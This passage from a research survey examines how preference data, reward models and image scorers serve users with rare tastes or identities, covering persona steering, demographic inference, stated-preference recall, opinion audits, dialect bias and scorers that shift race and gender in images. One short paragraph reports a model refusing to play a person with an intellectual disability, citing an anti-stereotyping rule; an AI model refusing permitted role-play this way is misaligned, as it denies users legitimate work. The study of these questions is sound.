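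To test whether the rare tastes could be learned at all, the researchers trained the P-RLHF model further on minority data alone. Minority accuracy rose to 86.7% on PersonalLLM and 82.7% on DSP, while majority accuracy fell to 74.5% and 49.4%. The rare tastes were evidently learnable, but much of the gain may have come from replacing a prior that favored common tastes with one that favored rare tastes. A model that ignored the user and ranked all three rare DSP styles above the common ones would get 75% of minority cases right.

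A cleaner test would give a fixed reward model increasingly long histories and compare its results with an exact Bayesian calculation, which is possible because the simulated population is known. The prior would be the likely cause if minority accuracy kept rising with history length, but flat accuracy would mean the model was not using the history properly.

P-RLHF did much better for minorities than the other two personalised methods, so how a reward model represents its users matters a great deal. But it was still 19 points less accurate for minorities than for majorities on PersonalLLM, and 9 points less accurate on DSP. In one case, a user with literary tastes preferred job-hunting advice in rhyme. P-RLHF scored the rhyme 3.77 lower than a more sober answer, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies a 2% chance that this user would choose it.

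### Describing an unusual person

A user can also be described to a model in words. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked seven models to write statements as a person with a given opinion and demographic trait. They call a persona incongruous if the trait makes the opinion less likely in American survey data, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion.

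Steerability was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The gap was widest in politics, where 92.5% of statements for congruous personas supported the intended opinion, compared with 75.9% for incongruous ones. For opinions about race the figures were 89.1% and 81.2%, and for gender 82.8% and 78.1%.

The models are unlikely to have forgotten part of the prompt, since it was short and put the trait and the opinion side by side. They are also unlikely to have a general problem following instructions, since they succeeded 91.6% of the time when the prompt gave a political opinion and no demographic trait. Adding a clashing trait made them worse. A prior about the group seems to compete with the explicit instruction. If so, the effect should grow steadily as the combination of trait and opinion gets rarer, which researchers could test with personas at many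 levels of rarity.

Many people hold such combinations of views. According to Liu, Diab and Fried, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

A model's own survey answers barely predicted how it could be steered. The models were easier to steer towards the side they had picked in the survey only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. An audit of default outputs would therefore not have found the problem.

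These results come from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and newer tests complicate the explanation. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) steered three models up or down on one of six traits, then compared the changes in the other five with how the traits correlate in people. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.40 to 0.44 when the models were steered low and −0.11 to 0.20 when they were steered high. A model that relied on an accurate prior about people would have matched the human pattern much more closely. Either these models' priors are wrong or steering has side effects largely unrelated to a prior.

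*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes models that refuse outright to adopt personas they treat as contradictory. One model also sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyping. More evidence about the person would not change that refusal, because it follows from a rule.

### Guesses from indirect cues

Models also infer things about users who have not described themselves. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some topics were neutral and others were stereotypically associated with a particular group. The researchers then used linear probes on the model's internal activity to identify which group it had assigned the user to.

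After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes were trained on sentences in which users introduced themselves, so they may partly have detected words associated with Asia rather than the model's inference about the user. Some answers also changed. When a user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

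In Bayesian terms, a love of miso soup can count as weak evidence that someone is Asian, though the user may well object. Such an inference is much harder to defend when the user has already stated an identity, since that statement should outweigh any number of hobbies. Yet when white or non-binary users talked about topics stereotypical of another group, Gemma's probe rated the stereotyped group as more likely than the stated one.

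The neutral conversations help separate forgetting from the influence of stereotypes. Llama's probes still recovered the stated identity more than 90% of the time at the end of a neutral conversation, but with clashing topics they assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Forgetting can't explain that difference. For Gemma, forgetting may explain part of the difference, because by another measure the stated gender remained the most probable in only 69% of neutral conversations.

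When asked directly about the user's gender or race, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. When the questions only hinted at gender, such as requests for recommendations, Gemma named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. An auditor would therefore learn little by directly asking a model what it had concluded about a user.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 newer models with 150 fictional users and measured over-inference, meaning conclusions about a user that the evidence does not support. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and it was higher for the first group in all 12 models. Facts that contradict a stereotype seem to reduce over-inference in these models. But most of the over-inference in both groups was fabrication, which a strong prior about demographic groups does not explain.

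In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions without demographic cues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer each writer's gender, race, social class, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they overwhelmingly described the writer as White, urban and highly educated, and most guessed male more often than female.

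The models made guesses mainly because the prompt asked for them. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient eliminated nearly all guesses about gender and race. The direction of the guesses is better evidence of a prior, but says little about how strong it is. The only options for race were Black and White, so a model that assigned a 60% probability to a White author and one that assigned 99% would both answer "White" every time. Asking for probabilities would distinguish them.

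*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) found similar defaults when five models invented people to fit answers to a personality questionnaire. The invented people were disproportionately young, educated, White, heterosexual and Western.

To see whether such guesses change ordinary answers, Panda and colleagues compared three models' normal answers with answers written for a man and for a woman. The normal answers were slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, for example, the distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman. The study did not test whether these differences made the answers less useful.

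### When the user has already said it

In all these cases the model has to infer something or reconcile conflicting information. The PrefEval benchmark, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), includes simpler cases, in which a user might say that she dislikes jazz, talk about other things for a while, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose requests for which a generic answer would probably violate the stated preference, so the scores overstate how often models fail in everyday use.

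After ten unrelated exchanges, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. The researchers then added a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, without restating them. The table gives the share of answers that respected the preference when users asked about restaurants while travelling.

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
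|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, Gemini usually acted on the preference only when reminded. It could still retrieve the preference but failed to apply it, which neither a weak memory nor an overwhelming prior would cause. After 300 exchanges, reminders no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer retrieve the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview still could, but it rarely did so without a reminder. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may need fewer reminders.

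PrefEval's design could also show how much the rarity of a preference matters. Researchers could state common and rare preferences equally far from the request, and test both with and without a reminder. If the reminder helped both equally, the model had not been using what it was told. If it helped mainly with common preferences, the prior would be the more likely cause, and a model could remember that the woman wants scripture and still write her secular letters.

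## Which groups' opinions and language text models favour

Most users tell a model little about who they are or what they believe, so its answers depend a good deal on the opinions it favours by default. Researchers usually identify whose opinions these are by asking the model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people who took the same survey.

### Scoring a model against a survey

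Suppose a survey asks how important religion is in people's lives. In one group, 40% answer "very", 30% "somewhat", 20% "not too" and 10% "not at all". A model given the same question assigns these answers probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Researchers score the match as

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) / (largest possible distance)

and average the result over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

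When the answers have a natural order, the usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 1% of the answers by two steps counts as much as moving 2% by one step. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. After the first, second and third answers, the group's running totals are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 10%, 30% and 60%. The gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to a distance of 1. With four answers the largest possible distance is 3, so alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

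For answers without an order, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores how close the answers are to one another. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the distance is

JS = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

and its largest possible value is 1. The table scores four imaginary models against the same group.

| Model's answers | Alignment, Wasserstein | Alignment, Jensen-Shannon |
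|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Always "very" | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Always "somewhat" | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 25% each | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The model that picks at random scores best on both measures, although its answers contain no information about the group. A model can therefore score high just because its answers are spread out and the group is divided. The model that always answers "somewhat" matches the group's average, which is exactly 2 if the answers are numbered from 1 to 4. Its only fault is censoring bias, but the Jensen-Shannon measure ranks it last.

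### Two audits that seem to disagree

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the dataset that most later work uses. It contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were.

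The base models best matched the opinions of people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback shifted towards the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off people. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
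| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

After feedback training, the order of the groups changed, but every group's score fell, even that of liberals, whom text-davinci-003 matched best. On most questions the model put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any large group of Democrats would give him. Feedback training therefore seems to have biased the model towards liberals but also severely narrowed the range of its answers, making it a poor match even for them. People aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers scored low with all nine models.

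In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven openly available reward models. Each model scored the possible answers to a survey question one at a time, and Elle converted each score r into a probability proportional to exp(r). On PRISM, the models' alignment with all respondents taken together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

The models agreed more about the order of the groups. On 493 OpinionQA questions, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. For citizenship it was 0.05, but that category has only two groups, and the average takes this value when five models favour one group and two favour the other. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

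Elle also tested adding a description of the target group to the prompt, in three formats. The effect sizes were tiny, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched a group better without the description. The seven models differed widely on tests of stereotypes. One often preferred stereotyped answers for every group, while others showed no clear preference.

The two audits conflict less than they appear to, although the liberal graduates favoured in the 2023 audit are nearly the opposite of the less educated Southerners favoured in Elle's. The liberal pattern appeared in OpenAI's feedback-trained models. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, which fitted people on low incomes best, as did the reward models Elle audited. Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so the ones Elle audited may have kept some of the base models' leaning. They also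 learned from different preference data, and two of the seven, Starling and UltraRM, learned partly from the judgements of other language models.

Some of the agreement between reward models could also reflect how divided each group is, rather than whose opinions the models reward. If a reward model scores all the answers to a question similarly, Elle's conversion gives them nearly equal probabilities, which best match the groups whose members are most divided. Comparing each reward model with a program that answers at random would show how much of the agreement this explains.

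### Nine attributes and the choices people made

Survey answers are an indirect guide to what people want from a chatbot. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used the actual choices of PRISM participants. For each pair of responses a participant had rated, they checked whether a reward model ranked them in the same order as the participant did. They calculated the rate of agreement for each group and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps among nine reward models.

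| Attribute | Smallest gap (percentage points) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 5.3 |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups tends to be larger when there are more groups or smaller samples, even if a model treats everyone alike. One reward model had a 10-point gap between religions that was not statistically significant, while another had a 7-point gap between locations that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Across the nine models, the evidence of a difference between groups is strongest for location and ethnicity.

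Even when a gap between groups is real, the reward model may not be the cause. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the groups asked about different things. Also, no model can agree very often with people whose own ratings are inconsistent.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and compared the rewards. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. American answers averaged −5.30 and Latin American ones −6.10. Suppose a model wrote a secular and a Christian condolence letter equally often, and their rewards differed by 0.61, as the non-religious and Christian answers' did. RLHF with β at 0.2 would then raise the secular letter's share to 95%. But GPT-4o wrote the answers, so the low scores may partly reflect how it caricatures Muslims or Buddhists,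 and answers from real members of those groups might score higher.

Li and colleagues also propose a fix called FaRM, which trains the reward model to give the same score to paired answers written from different groups' perspectives, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. For a reward model based on Llama 3.2, the average agreement gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but scores on four standard tests also fell, by between 5 and 11 points. For a smaller reward model based on Gemma, the gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points and the test scores fell by 3 to 6 points.

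These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the test data. The goal of equal scores is also odd, because a religious user wants the religious letter to score higher and a secular user wants the reverse. If the two letters score the same, RLHF keeps them in whatever proportion the starting model produced. The agreement gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at predicting the choices of well-served groups, which Li and colleagues acknowledge happened to some extent.

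### The same message in another dialect

Reward models can penalise how people write as well as what they think. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines 17 popular reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, compared with White Mainstream English. It tests separately whether the models predict people's preferences less accurately for texts in African American Language and whether they give those texts lower scores.

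A reward model can give lower scores to text in African American Language without misjudging what users want. A speaker of the dialect might well prefer a formal condolence letter in mainstream English, and a lower score for a letter in the dialect would then be correct. Worse prediction is clearer evidence of a problem, because it means the model's scores match people's actual choices less closely. If a reward model does penalise the dialect, a user who writes in it could get replies that never sound like her, even when she agrees with every opinion in them.

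### Beyond the United States

OpinionQA covers only Americans. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models with survey respondents in several countries and tests versions fine-tuned towards German or Mexican culture. Across 1,440 comparisons by demographic group, the German version matched respondents better in 42.5% and worse in 49.7%, while the Mexican version matched them better in 40.8% and worse in 48.5%. Neither version helped in the country it was tuned for, where each improved only 18 of 48 comparisons.

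On a question about happiness, the models fitted the oldest respondents better than the youngest, with scores of about 0.31 and 0.21, although the oldest groups supplied few data. The groups differed much less when the researchers compared only the centres of the distributions. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people over 65 were among the worst represented. Which age group a model fits best evidently depends on the model, the country and the question.

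A model can match a population's answers to every question and still misrepresent which opinions people hold together. If half of a population wants prayer in a condolence letter and half wants informal language, a developer also needs to know whether these are the same people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such patterns, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It compared a model prompted to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans, with one fine-tuned on posts from online forums where Germans and other groups answer questions. The fine-tuned model came closer to people's answers on individual questions. The prompted model was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither did this well. The researchers calculated these correlations from the average answers of only ten groups,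 so the correlations describe how groups differ more than how one person's opinions fit together.

### Whether the annotators caused it

Such gaps may reflect who supplied the preference data. Li and colleagues suggest that the models favour some regions because many annotators live there. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's models leaned towards people who resembled its contractors, but add that nobody can infer from this who the annotators were, because OpenAI's production data were not public.

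Candidate answers that leave out traditional values could also produce these gaps, as could the written guidelines that annotators follow. If the guidelines say that a condolence letter should not assume the reader's faith, religious annotators who follow them will also choose the secular letter, and hiring more religious annotators will change little.

Among possible causes other than preference data, pretraining has the best evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma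 favoured words about love and relationships. The original language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

The difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. It was still there with 77,000 comparisons, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. HelpSteer3 has only about 40,000. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. These results show that two developers could hire the same annotators and end up with models that favour different values. However, they come from one-word answers on a single dimension of values, so they don't explain why a particular group fares badly.

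Preference data also matter. Li and colleagues point to two reward models built on the same base, Mistral 7B, but trained on different preference data. One had a 15-point gap between religions and the other a 10-point gap. The datasets also differed in their prompts and candidate answers, so this comparison cannot isolate the annotators' effect.

To isolate the effect of who judges, an experiment has to change the raters and hold everything else constant. Ali, Zhao and colleagues came closest to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from a single pool on subjects related to gender. They then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants.

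The choice of annotators had a small effect on the models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. Each difference appeared only in the quality that had been rated. The way disagreement between annotators was handled had a larger effect. Training on all the ratings cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for training on the majority's verdict.

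GPT-4o-mini graded the results, so "more emotionally aware" reflects that model's standard. Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants had. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of annotators changes a model, but not that conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings. Testing that would require both groups to judge both models.

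Groups may not each prefer a model trained on their own members' data. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked 1,000 people whether a moderator could fairly delete one of two similar comments and keep the other, and trained classifiers on each group's answers. A classifier trained on a group's own answers usually predicted that group no better than classifiers trained on other groups' answers. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict regardless of who supplied the training data. The study tested classifiers rather than chatbots, but the result suggests that a group with low agreement scores may be hard to predict for reasons that more data from its members would not fix.

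Annotators might also pass on opinions they never expressed. To test this, researchers trained four copies of a small Qwen model on PRISM conversations about neutral subjects, each on about 600 comparisons from Americans, Britons, Chileans or Mexicans. They compared the copies with survey answers from all four countries. No copy reliably matched its own annotators' country better than the others. All four fitted American and British opinion best, as expected if pretraining had set their opinions. The American copy used slightly more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The model was small and the comparisons were few, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

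The largest study using simulated annotators did not vary the mix of people, although simulation would make this cheap. In a 2026 experiment described in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün simulated 5,000 Americans with census-like demographics and trained Llama 3 on all their preferences together. The model's advice improved slightly more for educated people. The effect of education was 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a hundredth of the difference between advice on relationships and advice on money and work. Because everyone's preferences went into one model, the study cannot show what a different mix of people would have changed. Llama 3 also generated the data and graded the results, so the effect may reflect only how the model represents educated people's preferences.

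## How annotators' preferences change who appears in images and video

A user who asks for a picture of a doctor may not specify the doctor's sex or race, but the picture will show both. Preference data can therefore change who appears in images as well as which users get what they want. The choice of who appears affects anyone who resembles the people a generator shows or leaves out, even if they don't use it.

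### Where preferences enter an image

Image generators learn people's preferences from reward models called scorers. Developers made two of the best known, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), by fine-tuning the CLIP model on people's choices between images. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web to measure how well an image matches a caption, so comparing either scorer with CLIP shows roughly what the preference data added.

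Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, describe several uses of scorers. Developers filter training images with them, fine-tune generators to raise the score, and pick the best of several finished images. They can also optimize the random noise from which a generator makes an image. A method called ReNO scores the image, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, and repeats this many times without altering the generator:

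new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × score(image, prompt)]

Here η is the step size, K is a term that regularizes the noise, and λ sets how much the score counts.

Annotators' preferences have their earliest effect when training images are filtered. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which selected training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to pass a common cut-off for high quality, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. When the researchers scored the Metropolitan Museum's public-domain collection, no African, Islamic or Egyptian work passed.

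The predictor learned mainly from the ratings of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, so an unrepresentative sample is a plausible cause. But the predictor also favours flat, figurative pictures over photographs of objects, which would lower the scores of many museum departments whatever culture their works came from.

### From labels to videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias from preference data through scorers to finished videos. Each prompt described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking, praying or driving, in a fixed setting. Some prompts also named one of seven ethnic groups, but none named a gender. The researchers made ten videos per prompt, and three vision-language models classified the main character's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. In a check on 400 videos, the models'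 combined labels matched the majority label from human raters 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity.

Annotators choosing between a man and a woman favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur by chance about half the time, so the Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence of any preference. White people made up 43% of the ethnicity counts in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but Cai and colleagues do not compare this with how often each group appeared in the candidate images, so the figures may reflect the available images more than annotators' choices.

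To test the scorers, the researchers generated still images of men and women doing the same things and scored them against prompts that did not mention gender. They then fine-tuned one video generator with each of several scorers. The table gives the average gap between men's and women's scores in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean men scored higher. The share of men in the videos is the published gender score converted to a percentage.

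| Scorer | Score gap | Men in videos after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that preference labels can change who appears. Cai and colleagues trained both scorers on the same 2.94 million pairs of images of men and women, marking the man as preferred in one version and the woman in the other. Reversing the labels changed the share of men in the videos by 33 percentage points.

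The results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore are harder to explain. Their average gaps did not differ significantly from CLIP's, yet tuning with them greatly reduced the share of men. HPSv2.1 reduced it even more than the scorer trained to always favour women did. A scorer's average preference on still images is evidently a poor predictor of how tuning with it will change a video generator. The researchers did not tune a generator with CLIP, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the preference data.

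The rest of the training also affects who appears. T2V-Turbo is an existing video generator that its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other scorers. The share of men in its videos rose from 88% to 92% after this tuning.

The published ethnicity scores make the changes look larger than they were. The score for White over-representation fell from 0.64 before tuning to 0.37 with HPSv2.0. Each score is a group's share of the videos minus an even share, and the numbers add up only if the even share was a quarter when four groups appeared and a half when only two did. Adding the even share back gives a White share of 89% before tuning, 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Black and East Asian people appeared in only a handful of the 420 videos before tuning, and in none after tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1.

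Tuning also made characters' apparent gender more consistent within each video. It stayed the same across all sampled frames in 88.5% of videos before tuning and in 98.3% after tuning with HPSv2.0. Changes in apparent gender between frames are a technical fault, but removing them also makes a skewed set of characters look more natural.

### Raising the score of a finished image

Magid and colleagues used ReNO to see how images change as their scores rise. One set of prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women, often doing ordinary things such as eating a pizza. After optimization for PickScore, an automatic classifier flagged more of the images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, with an increase of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of exposed skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

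To test changes in apparent race and gender, the researchers used prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They searched for starting noise that produced an image of, for example, a Black woman, then optimized that noise for each scorer using the same prompt. The table shows how often the apparent race or gender changed.

| Scorer | Black to White | Asian to White | Woman to man | Man to woman |
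|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 8% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| ImageReward | 80% | 84% | 39% | 10% |
| HPS | 86% | 93% | 16% | 13% |
| CLIP | 33% | 40% | 26% | 13% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 6% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Control | 10% | 15% | 9% | 3% |

ImageReward is another scorer trained on human preferences. The control is a formula that depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image, so its row shows how often the labels change without any learned preference. When the researchers maximized the HPS score, Black subjects became White more than eight times as often as with the control, while 99% of White subjects stayed White. When they minimized the score instead, 16% of White subjects became Black, compared with 1% for the control.

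The differences between scorers are less certain, because ReNO gives each scorer its own weight and may not have optimized equally strongly for all of them. The groups were also uneven, with 1,114 White subjects, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino, partly because the search for starting noise often failed.

### Matched images and the limits of appearance

Magid and colleagues also scored sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to assess whether an image shows what the prompt describes, ranked White people highest for flattering descriptions but much lower for unflattering ones. A general preference for images of White people could explain the HPS result, but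 the VQAScore result looks more like a stereotype linking race to character.

Gender affected scores most for prompts about occupations. In one set of faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations. Scorers tended to favour the gender that more often holds the job in the United States. The only exceptions were mostly female jobs, a substantial number of which had higher scores for men. The gaps were smaller in images with uniforms and workplaces.

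The racial rankings may not hold for other images. Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly below an even share and Middle Eastern people highest. Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and the scores may reflect those differences instead.

Measuring race from appearance is another problem, because a generated person has no race or gender to report and a classifier can only measure resemblance. Magid and colleagues compared each image with the average CLIP representation of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. When CLIP also supplies the score being optimized, optimization might change features that the classifier detects but a person would barely notice. The researchers considered measuring skin tone instead, but lighting affected the estimates too much. Their results therefore concern perceived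 race, and a darker or lighter image is not enough to show that it changed. The classifier for sexual content may also flag some bodies more readily than others.

### When a taste overrides the request

All of these prompts left details for the generator to fill in. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested what happens when the user explicitly asks for something most people dislike. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add features such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Generators then made one image from each original caption and one from the altered version. The scorers had to pick the image that better matched the altered caption.

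CLIP picked the right image 91% of the time and BLIP, a similar model without preference training, 97%. PickScore picked it 85% of the time, HPSv2.1 57% and the newer HPSv3 38%. The deliberately unattractive image was the right answer in nearly every pair, so the test measures how readily a scorer accepts such an image on request, not how well it judges images in general. The language model that had altered the prompts also labelled which image was right, though its labels agreed closely with human judgements.

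CLIP and BLIP could evidently match these prompts to images, so the difficulty of the prompts doesn't explain HPSv3's low score. Preference training seems to have made HPSv3 favour attractive images even when the user wants something else. In a narrower test with faces, HPSv3 picked the angry face for a prompt describing anger 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

The bias also appeared in DanceFlux, a version of the Flux image generator fine-tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Only about 36% of the images it made for the unusual requests matched those requests better than its ordinary images did.

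Users who want grim, badly lit pictures are in a minority, and HPSv3's training data probably contained few choices like theirs. Its developers required annotators to agree with professional artists 80% of the time and kept only comparisons on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, but recruiting older people would help these users little if the filter then removed unusual choices.

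In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found a similar override with faces. They asked the PixArt-α generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimized the noise for HPSv2.1. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In a smaller test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all those that changed age group became younger. A preference for attractive faces can therefore change the demographics of the people shown, even if no annotator meant to favour young women.

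### An unrepresentative sample or a shared prejudice

A scorer may be skewed because its annotators were unrepresentative, or because they had a bias that most of the target population shares. The skew may also come from the vision model that developers used to build the scorer.

Comparing reward models built on CLIP with CLIP itself can show which biases they inherited and which came from preference training. CLIP alone turned 33% of Black subjects White, against 10% for the control, so some of the association probably predates the preference data. HPSv2.0's bias toward men is absent from CLIP, so it must come from the later training. But that training includes prompts and candidate images as well as annotators' choices, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Magid and colleagues did not test BLIP, the model ImageReward was built on, so it is unclear which of ImageReward's biases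 were inherited.

None of these studies can separate the effect of unrepresentative annotators from that of a widely shared prejudice, because none trained scorers on different groups' judgements of the same images. Pick-a-Pic's users were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether PickScore sexualizes women because those users had unusual tastes or common ones.

The evidence is better for a shared bias toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

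The same preference for attractive faces appears in scorers trained on several datasets. When the researchers edited faces along 40 attributes, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the scores of four of the five preference-trained scorers (correlations of 0.49 to 0.68). It was not the strongest for CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Because this bias recurs across separately collected datasets, it is more likely to be widespread than the preference for men or women, which changed direction between HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. But the annotator pools may all have been skewed the same way, for example towards young people who spend a lot of time online.

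To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show the same images to a representative sample and to the usual annotators, then train a scorer on each group's choices, starting from the same model. If only the scorer trained on the usual annotators' choices led an image generator to turn Black doctors White, better recruitment would help. If both scorers did, the representative sample would accurately reflect the population's prejudice, and whether a developer should follow it would be a question of fairness rather than sampling.

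## What happens to outputs across society and over repeated training

Someone who settles for a model-written condolence letter that isn't quite what she wanted bears the loss herself. When millions of people settle this way with the same model, condolence letters start to resemble one another and may end up in the data that train the next model. Castro and colleagues extend their theory to both the growing similarity and the retraining.

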